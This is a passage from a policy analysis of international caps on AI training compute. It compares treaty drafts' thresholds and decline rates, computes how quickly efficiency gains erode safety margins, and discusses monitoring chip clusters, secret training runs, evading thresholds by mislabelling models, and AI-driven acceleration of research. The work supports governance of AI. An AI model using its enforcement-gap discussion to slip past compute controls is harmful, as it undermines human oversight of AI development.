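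| 5× | 8 × 10^21 FLOP | 8× less | 8× more |
| 10× | 10^21 FLOP | 64× less | Unchanged |

Over three years, a cap matched to the faster field falls 1,000-fold, while the slower field needs a fall of only about 16-fold. The extra 64-fold reduction equals about four and a half years of progress in the slower field. A cap matched to the slower field falls too slowly for the faster one, which would use up a 100-fold margin in 3.3 years. A compromise of 5-fold a year is too fast for the slower field and too slow for the faster one.

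The more compute the slower field's models use, the sooner the cap would hurt it. According to Epoch AI, several leading protein models took 10^22 FLOP or more to train. Nobody knows how fast the compute needed to match such models is falling. Assuming it fell 2.5-fold a year while the cap fell 10-fold, after 3.3 years nobody could legally train a new model as good as an old 10^22 FLOP one. For xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap that took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, that point would come in under five months.

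### Treating fields differently

The simplest policy is one cap that falls as fast as training efficiency improves in the fastest field. Inspectors then need only count FLOP and don't have to decide what kind of model a developer is training. Governments would have to consider only fields that could produce the capability they want to prevent, because the fastest rate on record is too extreme to adopt. OpenAI's 5-fold saving on Dota 2 in two months would compound to about 16,000-fold a year. If governments want to prevent superintelligence, the rate for general-purpose models is the natural choice, though the cap would also block harmless models in slower fields.

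Governments could instead set a separate threshold for each field. The United States did this in an executive order of October 2023 that required developers to report large training runs. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" it was 10^23. The government revoked the order after 15 months, according to the Longterm Wiki. The lower threshold reflected the special risks of biology, not how fast the field was improving. The order allowed the Secretary of Commerce to update the definitions but set no schedule for lowering either threshold. Separate falling caps would need a decline rate for each field, and no such rate is available for biology.

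Deciding which threshold applies can also be difficult. Galactica, a language model from 2022, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its training data included protein and gene databases. Epoch AI thinks the biological threshold probably didn't cover it, because most of its data was not biological. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, so a developer could include all 7 billion or so known protein sequences and still be subject only to the general threshold. Such a model might match or outperform smaller biological models that the order did cover.

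A better test might be the amount of compute used on biological data. If a tenth of the tokens in a 10^25 FLOP run were protein sequences, the run would have used 10^24 FLOP on them, ten times the biological threshold. Inspectors would need access to the training data to check this, because many protein models have the same basic design as language models. The test would also miss whatever a model learned about biology from ordinary text.

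Fine-tuning complicates both tests. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database started from an existing model. If the earlier training counts, a developer could exceed the biological threshold by adding a little protein data to a large language model. If it doesn't count, the same developer could give a powerful general model biological skills and stay far below the threshold. The top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as more specialised biological models, according to Epoch AI, so a threshold that catches the protein language models may miss the specialised ones.

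Exemptions for narrow uses would let approved projects exceed the cap, for instance to train a model that only recognises tumours in scans. Governments would not need to measure an efficiency rate for every field, but they would have to check that each project was safe as well as narrow, since a model that designs viruses is also narrow. Developers' own records would be little help, since Epoch AI found that developers had reported any risk assessment or test for dangerous abilities before release for only 3% of the biological models in its database.

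Exempt projects could also speed up progress elsewhere. Researchers developed the transformer for translation and now also use it for images and proteins. If large exempt runs led to methods that worked equally well in general models, the main cap would have to fall faster.

Each exemption would therefore need its own limit. The largest biology-specific runs have used about 10^24 FLOP, so a fixed limit at that level would let the field continue at its present scale. But if the main cap started at the same level and fell 10-fold a year, after three years a developer who passed off a general model as a biological one could use 1,000 times the compute that the main cap allowed. Inspections of exempt projects would have to become stricter as the main cap fell. Exemptions are easier to justify for image recognition than for biology, because inspectors can check that image-recognition training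 data consist of labelled pictures, while even an honest biology project may be dangerous.

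## Starting thresholds and decline rates in published proposals

Most published proposals for a cap on training compute specify a starting level, but under the treaty drafts governments would decide later how fast the cap should fall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in 2023 for a ceiling that would move down as training became more efficient, but he named neither a level nor a rate. Later authors have chosen levels from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP.

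Three texts are complete treaty drafts. The earliest is in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 shares much of its text with *A Tentative Draft*.

Two comparisons cover other thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, including Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, and recommends its own Conditional AI Safety Treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

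| Proposal | Bans runs above | Regulates or monitors runs above | How the limit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Review at least once a year; expected to fall; no rate |
| *If Anyone Builds It* treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | A new agency may change it; no rate |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | A technical body may change it, subject to US and Chinese vetoes; no rate |
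| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | 10^23 FLOP, or 2.5 × 10^25 for a joint laboratory | Not listed | Not listed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not listed | Not listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Not listed |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Not listed |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | No fixed level | A level that AI safety institutes choose | The institutes revise it; no rate |

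"Not listed" means that the comparison which gives the threshold doesn't give that detail.

### Miotti's treaty

Miotti would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Unlike a cap on new training runs, this would also cover existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that threshold as of mid-2025, but their own proposal would let people keep using old models.

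Developers of models trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules, such as risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they take. That clause would make a dangerous model illegal even if its training compute was below the cap, but inspectors could apply it only once they knew what the model could do.

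Miotti expects both thresholds to fall, because better algorithms and other improvements, such as new ways of prompting, will reduce the compute a dangerous system needs. Governments would meet in Geneva to review the upper threshold one year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that. The treaty also commits them to negotiate over an international agency that would adjust both thresholds. It gives neither the governments nor the agency a formula for these changes. The agency could lift the ban altogether if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

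The definition of FLOP would also need work. The treaty counts single-precision (32-bit) operations, but developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and there is no rule for converting between these formats.

Scher and colleagues chose the same number as Miotti, but their cap is less strict because it came two years later, after efficiency had improved. By late 2025, a cap as strict as Miotti's original would have been about 10^23 FLOP if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, or 10^22 if it improved 10-fold.

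### Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose 10^24

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute could not calculate how much training compute would make a model dangerous. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its training compute, but only while algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. The institute thinks reliable predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that improvement. Until then, it prefers to base the threshold on existing models and set it well below the training compute of the largest ones.

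Scher and colleagues compare the cap with two near-frontier models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The cap is slightly lower than either, but would still allow a training run costing around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues say this level is below the point where they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms, and that it leaves some buffer against better algorithms. They want that buffer partly to cover progress made before any agreement takes effect.

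A higher threshold would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 on 1,000. The institute decided to give ease of enforcement little weight.

Above the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors should notice any new method. The threshold has to be high enough that hobbyists and people doing ordinary computing don't cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far appeared innocuous. Because nobody checks below the threshold, the institute accepts that it is gambling not only on the cap itself but also that illegal research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough for a superintelligence.

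Scher and colleagues cite arms control precedents in defense of a cap that some existing models already exceed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. These precedents support setting a limit below current practice. They are less helpful on how to lower one over time, because 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model every year, while the force of a 150-kiloton explosion stays the same.

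### Who could lower the cap

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has no schedule of cuts. Instead, it would start with low thresholds, slow algorithmic progress by limiting research, and allow the thresholds to be changed.

A technical body would use that power. It could test the models from legal runs above 10^22 FLOP to learn whether efficiency was improving despite the ban on research. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director could lower a threshold at once. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. At first the council would consist only of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

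In the *If Anyone Builds It* version, the director has the same thirty-day power, but the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority would decide, so no single country could block a cut. Scher and colleagues argue for the smaller council, saying that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to consent to changes. That is plausible while the two countries agree about the danger, but if one of them thought a higher cap gave it an advantage, it could keep the cap where it was by withholding its consent.

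If governments deadlock under a discretionary power, the cap stays flat while efficiency improves. Under a fixed schedule, the cap would keep falling unless they agreed to stop it, so the country that wanted a higher cap would have to persuade the other.

The list of approved techniques strengthens the case for a flat cap. It covers methods of selecting and generating data as well as algorithms. If inspectors enforced it perfectly, developers training above 10^22 FLOP would keep using the methods they had when the agreement began. The efficiency rate for those runs would be close to 1, so the cap would not need to fall. The list would not slow efficiency gains in runs below 10^22 FLOP or in secret runs.

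### Why the clusters to be monitored also shrink

In defending their limits on research, Scher and colleagues remark that if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, the size of chip cluster that governments must monitor also falls 3-fold a year. If the chips are equally fast and the run takes equally long, a third of the compute needs a third of the chips. The draft requires governments to monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table shows what happens to that reasoning if efficiency improves 3-fold a year:

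| Years after the start | Compute that matches the original 10^24 FLOP run | Time on 16 H100s | H100s that could do it in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 730 days | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 243 days | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 days | 0.6 |

After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 could do at the start. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10-fold a year, this would take 14 months, and at 60-fold about eight. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

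Lowering the official cap doesn't solve this problem because, as Barnett points out, better algorithms also let people train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters.

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their large cooling equipment. This estimate comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller clusters. A cluster of 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, the cluster required would shrink from 10,000 H100s to 100 in 4.2 years. At 10-fold a year, this would take two years.

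The institute admits that its limit of 16 H100s probably can't be reliably monitored even at the start. A higher cap would be easier to enforce. By the same two-year reasoning, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would require governments to find clusters larger than about 16,000 H100s, which satellites can probably do if nobody is hiding them. If that cap fell 3-fold a year, it would take 6.3 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, when governments would have to find clusters of little more than 16 H100s. A low starting cap therefore protects more against better algorithms but leaves governments little room to lower it further and still enforce it.

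Tracking new chips could ease the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if governments followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored facility, they would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement began. A falling threshold would raise the cost of monitoring known facilities, but inspectors could still see what each chip was doing. Chips missed in the first search would remain a danger, and each year fewer of them would be needed to pose one. Public sources leave roughly a million existing AI chips unaccounted for.

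### Higher caps with limits on speed

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose caps a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, both also limit processing speed, to 10^19 operations per second in *A Narrow Path* (about 10,000 H100s at peak speed) and 10^20 in *Keep the Future Human* (about 100,000).

A limit on computing speed can restrict training more than a cap on total compute. If the speed limit applies to all the chips used for one run combined, a developer under *A Narrow Path* would need 3.2 years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP, and could reach only about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in six months. Under *Keep the Future Human*, a developer could reach the cap in 116 days.

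A speed limit, like a cap, becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. When training becomes three times as efficient, a developer can produce the same model on the same hardware in a third of the time, or a better one in the original time. Governments would have to lower both limits together. Lowering only the cap would soon leave the speed limit with no effect. If they lowered only the speed limit, developers could compensate with longer runs until they reached the cap.

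### Proposals that leave the level open or expect it to rise

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would choose the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. Scholefield and colleagues treat compute as a first filter, so a developer could train a model of any size if it passed audits during training. Governments would halt the run only if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

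A threshold of this kind still has to fall, or dangerous models will eventually go unaudited. But the institutes could set it very low without banning anything, so a mistake would do less harm than under a cap. The proposal depends instead on good tests, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations cannot yet show that a model is safe.

Their review includes two other thresholds that trigger oversight. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25 FLOP. PauseAI would also cover any model that its developer expects to be more capable than GPT-4. That test would never need lowering, since it refers to a fixed level of capability. PauseAI concedes that the test may be hard to enforce, because capabilities are hard to predict.

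Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers when governments should raise a cap like the one in the Scher draft. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. He gives no starting level or decline rate. He also says that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development.

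This affects Finke's timetable, because a flat cap loosens as training becomes more efficient, even before anyone has met his conditions. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the effective compute allowed under the cap would grow 243-fold in five years and about 2,200-fold in seven. If it improves 10-fold a year, the effective compute would grow 100,000-fold in five years. Governments that wanted to relax the cap only after meeting Finke's conditions would have to lower it in the meantime.

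### The margin each proposal leaves

The margin formula shows how long each cap would last if governments never lowered it. For a flat cap, the time is ln M / ln a. Suppose that the best model at the start took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that governments want to stop anyone from surpassing it. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP the margin is

M = (5 × 10^26) / 10^24 = 500

If algorithmic progress continued without restriction, it would close that gap in 5.7 years at 3-fold a year, 2.7 years at 10-fold and 1.5 years at 60-fold. The table gives the same calculation for the other caps:

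| Cap | Proposals | Margin (M) | Life at 3× a year | Life at 10× a year | Life at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, ordinary developers | 5,000 | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | Miotti; *If Anyone Builds It*; Scher and colleagues | 500 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 50 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
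| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, joint laboratory | 20 | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | 0.5 | None | None | None |

Miotti assumes that governments will keep agreeing to cuts. His treaty doesn't limit algorithmic research, so its margin would shrink at the unrestricted rate. At a rate of 10-fold a year, the conference could meet only twice before the margin was gone.

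Scher and colleagues assume that research limits would slow progress a great deal. They want a halt that could last for decades. For a flat cap with a margin of 500 to last 20 years, efficiency could improve by no more than

500^(1/20) ≈ 1.36-fold a year

That is near the bottom of a range of 1.3-fold to 2.1-fold a year. The range assumes that progress would be 10-fold a year without a ban, and it relies on Scher's speculative guess about how much a ban would cut research effort. At 2.1-fold, the margin would last 8.4 years. The draft therefore needs either a very effective research ban or later cuts to the cap. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty has the same numbers and also bans research, so it depends on the same assumption.

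A threshold of 10^22 FLOP also leaves a 50,000-fold margin between unchecked runs and the old frontier. Unrestricted progress would close that margin in 9.8 years at 3-fold a year, 4.7 years at 10-fold and 2.6 years at 60-fold. After that, a developer could match the old frontier with a run it did not have to report.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a starting cap ten times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose. Governments could keep the higher cap flat for 20 years only if efficiency improved by less than 1.22-fold a year. If it improved faster, they would have to start lowering the cap sooner.

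Bilge's treaty assumes instead that a single joint laboratory can safely do training runs 250 times larger than anyone else's. The 10^23 FLOP cap on other developers would leave a large margin, but the laboratory could pass the old frontier in less than three years at any of these rates. If its methods leaked, the margin for other developers would also shrink faster.

The 10^27 FLOP caps cannot freeze capability at the starting level, because they are already twice the size of the largest run in this example. They make sense only if dangerous capabilities lie well above the frontier. A dangerous model might, for example, take 10^28 FLOP with current methods, which is ten times the cap. A flat cap would then last 2.1 years if training efficiency improved 3-fold a year, one year at 10-fold and seven months at 60-fold. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* adds some protection. If developers trained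 for no more than six months, their largest runs would be about a third of the size of the best existing one, which would keep capability from rising above the starting level for about a year at 3-fold and six months at 10-fold.

All these margins may be too generous. They are based on the compute that the leading developer used, but the true margin depends on the least compute that would reach the same capability, which may be far lower. Matching gpt-oss-120B, one of the institute's reference models, which it calls near-frontier, would take only five times the 10^24 FLOP cap. Progress of 3-fold a year would close that gap in 18 months, and progress of 10-fold a year would close it in eight, quite possibly before an agreement took effect. For the very best models, the true margin is probably between 5 and 500 times the cap. If it were 50 rather than 500, the cap would last 3.6 years instead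 of 5.7 at 3-fold a year, and 1.7 years instead of 2.7 at 10-fold.

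## Choosing a decline rate when the estimates disagree

A schedule has to use one number, but the estimates differ. Two researchers who know the evidence well have published overall judgements. Anson Ho, in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, puts efficiency gains at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Scher, in his December 2025 post for MIRI, puts them at 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Each therefore gives a 10% chance that the true rate is above the top of his range.

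The two judgements differ slightly in scope, since Ho's covers all training, including post-training, and Scher's covers catch-up progress in the last couple of years and the next one. Neither was describing a world with a cap. The judgements are not independent, because both rely on the same few studies and Ho credits Scher with inspiring the essay. A third judgement comes from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, the critic who, like Scher, made a forecast for September 2026. Shah's forecast implies a 13-fold yearly gain, with an 80% interval of about 4-fold to 63-fold.

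Most single studies report narrower ranges, because their intervals usually assume that the method is right. One calculation in the appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2.6-fold to 4.8-fold. Another in the same paper gives 20-fold, with an interval of 7-fold to 40-fold. The intervals do not overlap, so at least one misses the true rate. An overall judgement has to allow for the chance that a whole method is wrong. Ho claims little precision for his own numbers, which he says might change from one day to the next.

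### Biases in both directions

Several known biases make the measured rates too high. Developers train for popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. Scher's compute figures generally leave out post-training, which makes recent models seem to have used less compute than they did, though he believes the missing share is under 10% for the vast majority of them. Ho's own estimate of a 10-fold yearly gain implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He finds this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain part of the difference, but he isn't sure they explain all of it.

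Other biases make the measured rates too low. The 3-fold estimate leaves out post-training, and Scher says he should have realized that this omission made it wrong as an overall rate. Companies keep the training compute of many leading models secret, so some of the most efficient models may be missing from the data. Long-run averages also hide recent acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change in pace.

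The newest evidence suggests a further acceleration, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and staff interviews, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributes most of the speedup to help from AI.

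A rough calculation shows what that could mean for a cap. Suppose that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, that training compute grew 5-fold a year throughout, and that efficiency used to improve 3-fold a year. Effective compute then grew 15-fold a year before the acceleration and 15^1.9, or about 170-fold, a year afterwards. Dividing by the 5-fold growth in training compute leaves an efficiency gain of about 34-fold a year, or 12-fold at the bottom of METR's interval. These figures are uncertain because they depend on one company's scores and an assumed starting rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which follows the best model from any developer, shows steady progress of 14 index points a year since September 2024. Still, METR's finding makes it hard to dismiss the upper half of Ho's range.

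Nobody has measured these biases well enough to subtract them, so they have to stay in the interval.

### What caution costs

On a logarithmic scale, both researchers' intervals are symmetrical around their best guesses. If each judgement follows a bell curve on that scale, a government can calculate the yearly cut that has any chosen probability of being fast enough:

log g = log(median) + z × (log(top of interval) − log(median)) / 1.28

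Here z is the number of standard deviations for the chosen probability (0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%). The table also shows how long the cap would take to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers would not have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP.

| Chance that the cut is fast enough | Yearly cut (Ho) | Time to 10^22 FLOP (Ho) | Yearly cut (Scher) | Time to 10^22 FLOP (Scher) |
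|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10× | 24 months | 20× | 18 months |
| 75% | 23× | 18 months | 67× | 13 months |
| 90% | 50× | 14 months | 200× | 10 months |
| 95% | 79× | 13 months | 380× | 9 months |

A cut set at the median has a 50% chance of being too slow. A 3-fold cut has about a one-in-six chance of being fast enough on either judgement.

Choosing a faster decline rate as a precaution restricts training only slightly more at first, but far more later. On Ho's judgement, raising the chance of success from 50% to 90% means cutting the cap 50-fold a year instead of 10-fold. If the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP, the faster rate brings it to 10^22 only ten months sooner. After five years, however, the cap would be 3 × 10^15 FLOP instead of 10^19, and a single H100 at peak speed could reach it in about three seconds. At 200-fold a year, the cap would be 3 × 10^12 FLOP, which the same chip could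 reach in about three thousandths of a second.

The cuts above are large enough for the cap to keep pace with efficiency from the first day. A government that starts with an M-fold margin and needs the agreement to last only T years can divide the yearly cut by M^(1/T). With a 100-fold margin and a five-year term, the divisor is 2.5, which lowers the yearly cut with a 90% chance of success from 50-fold to 20-fold on Ho's judgement and from 200-fold to 80-fold on Scher's. If efficiency grew as fast as the original cut allowed for, the margin would be gone by the end of the term.

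### How errors add up

If governments misjudge the average rate of efficiency improvement, the error compounds every year. If they cut the cap 10-fold a year but efficiency improves 20-fold, the largest legal run will have twice the intended effective compute after one year, 32 times as much after five and about 1,000 times as much after ten.

Random variation from year to year does less harm, because fast years and slow years partly cancel. If the average rate is right but each year's gain is typically off by a factor of d in one direction or the other, then

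typical error after t years = d^√t

With d equal to 2, the typical error is 4.7-fold after five years and 9-fold after ten. A fixed margin can absorb errors of that size, but the error from a wrong average eventually exceeds any fixed margin. The researchers' wide intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the average, which is more dangerous.

A lower starting cap is a better safeguard against sudden gains, such as those from the transformer or reasoning models, than a faster decline. If governments prepared for a 10-fold jump by cutting the cap by an extra factor of 1.6 every year, the extra cuts would offset at most a 1.6-fold gain in the first year. If no jump came, the cap would be about 100 times too strict after ten years. Starting the cap ten times lower would fully offset one 10-fold jump from the first day, and the added strictness would stay at a factor of ten.

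### Weighing the two kinds of loss

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says its threshold is meant to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. If the cap falls too slowly, someone may train a dangerous model, but if it falls too fast, people lose useful models and the research that would have produced them.

Let L be the loss for each power of ten by which the cap ends up too loose, and S the loss for each power of ten by which it ends up too strict. Raising the yearly cut slightly reduces the first loss if the true rate is above the cut, and adds to the second if the true rate is below it. The best cut is the one at which the two effects balance. If P is the probability that the true rate is below the cut, then

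P × S = (1 − P) × L

P = L / (L + S)

If a cap that is too loose is as bad as one that is too tight, governments should use the median estimate. If it is three times as bad, they should use the 75th percentile, and if it is nine times as bad, the 90th. Based on Ho's judgement, the cap would then fall 10-fold, 23-fold or 50-fold a year, respectively.

The rule is less helpful for people who think a dangerous model could kill everyone. If a cap that is too loose is 99 times as bad as one that is too tight, the rule gives the 99th percentile, which is about 190-fold a year on Ho's judgement and 1,300-fold on Scher's. Each figure is far above the top of that researcher's 80% interval, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the bell curve. The rule also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the error, which is not true here. A slightly loose cap does no harm while there is still margin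 left, and once someone has trained a catastrophic model, further looseness hardly matters. Someone who holds this view would gain more from a lower starting cap than from a more extreme percentile.

### The case for a strict rate

The main argument for a strict cap is that governments can raise a cap that turns out too low, but may be unable to contain a model that turns out to be dangerous. A strict cap would also take less from people than it first appears, mostly further improvement in general-purpose models. The institute's agreement would let people keep using existing models, and it leaves room for exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

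The rate could also rise after governments have fixed the schedule. The acceleration that METR measured came from unreleased Anthropic models. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the most capable of these models reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These self-reports are a poor measure of research progress, but METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop the trend. If such models existed when an agreement began, researchers could keep using them to look for more efficient methods.

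### The case for a moderate rate

The strongest argument for a moderate rate is that the high rates come from years when compute grew rapidly, and a cap would end that growth. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the gain it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. The other improvements amount to only about 2.6-fold in total from 2012 to 2023. If future progress followed the same pattern, a 50-fold yearly cut would destroy a great deal of value to offset gains that never arrived. Whether it would is very uncertain, because the paper leaves out post-training and does not test better data, two of the most likely sources of recent gains.

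A very fast decline would also make the cap harder to enforce. With 50-fold yearly cuts, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would drop in about 14 months below 10^22 FLOP, the reporting threshold that the institute set high enough to exempt hobbyists. Governments would then have to police people they had meant to leave alone, or tolerate widespread violations, in which case the cap would bind only the developers willing to obey it.

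This weakens the case for a fast decline more than the case for caution. A government worried that efficiency is improving quickly can start with a lower cap, cut it at a moderate rate and use the time this gives it to measure the true rate of improvement. If it cuts the cap 10-fold a year while efficiency improves 50-fold, it needs a 25-fold margin to last two years and a margin of more than 3,000-fold to last five.

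### Three designs compared

Suppose again that the best existing model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that governments want no new model to surpass it. They consider three designs:

- **Low and flat.** The cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and never changes.
- **High and fast.** The cap starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls 50-fold a year.
- **Corrected yearly.** The cap starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls 10-fold in the first year. At the end of each year, governments measure how much efficiency has improved since the start. They reset the cap so that the largest legal run is again worth 10^25 FLOP with the starting methods, and use the latest measured rate for the next year's cuts.

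The table shows the effective compute of the largest legal run after five years for three possible true rates. It assumes that the rate is constant and that governments measure it accurately.

| Design | True rate 3× a year | True rate 10× a year | True rate 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and flat | 2 × 10^26 | 10^29 | 3 × 10^32 |
| High and fast | 8 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^22 | 10^26 |
| Corrected yearly | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

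The flat cap works best if the true rate is 3-fold. It allows more capable models than the other designs and still keeps them below the old frontier for the full five years. If the rate is 10-fold, new models pass the old frontier after 2.7 years, and if it is 50-fold, they pass it after 1.6 years.

The high cap with a fast decline never lets new models pass the old frontier, provided that progress is smooth and no faster than 50-fold. But if the true rate is 3-fold, this cap cuts the permitted effective compute by a factor of more than a million. It also protects least against surprises at the start, because its initial margin is only 5. A 10-fold jump in efficiency on the first day would immediately allow new models to reach the old frontier legally. The same jump would reduce the flat cap's margin from 500 to 50 and the corrected cap's from 50 to 5.

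The corrected cap is the only one of the three that does reasonably well at every rate. It does worst at the end of the first year. If the true rate is 50-fold, the largest legal run is then equivalent to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, still only a tenth of the old frontier. Governments would have about 2.4 years to complete the first measurement before new models caught up with that frontier.

Correcting the rate cannot keep a cap enforceable, though. To hold effective compute at 10^25, the legal limit has to fall to 10^22 FLOP after 6.3 years if the true rate is 3-fold a year, after three years if it is 10-fold, and after 21 months if it is 50-fold. After five years at the 10-fold rate, the limit would be 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could reach in 28 hours at peak speed. Governments using the corrected design would see that they were running out of time, but they would need some other way to slow progress.

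### What yearly measurement would need

Governments could measure efficiency by training test models. Before the agreement started, they would train reference models with different amounts of compute, for example from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP, using the best methods available, and record their scores on a set of private tests. Each year they would train new models with the latest methods and data. If a new model trained with 10^21 FLOP matched the old one trained with 10^22, efficiency would have improved 10-fold.

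Comparing every new model with the original reference models matters more than precision. If each comparison is off by up to a factor of two, the cap will be off by no more than a factor of two at each correction. If governments instead measured each year's gain separately and always underestimated it by half, the errors would compound, and the cap would be 32 times too loose after five years. After six months, a test accurate to within 30% could already distinguish between annual efficiency gains of 3-fold, 10-fold and 50-fold, because efficiency would have improved 1.7-fold, 3.2-fold and 7-fold respectively.

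Each test would need repeated runs. METR (2026) had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The record run takes less than two minutes, but training times vary so much by chance that testers have to average many runs. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress until METR retested their final methods and found no improvement. The contest measures time, so governments would have to adapt it to count FLOP. Small tests can also miss gains that appear only at scale. METR notes that developers may not learn how well a pre-training method works in a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on training.

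Governments would also need to know the best methods, many of which are secret. They could pay their own researchers to look for savings. METR estimates very roughly that each 1% improvement in the NanoGPT contest takes 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,400. At that rate, a 3-fold saving would take about 110 such improvements and cost around $270,000. Both a government and a group planning a secret training run could easily afford that.

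Inspectors would need access to internal data to assess the methods that companies already have. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote after METR's assessment that outsiders and policy makers struggle to know how fast AI progress is accelerating because most research happens inside the leading companies. METR concluded that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

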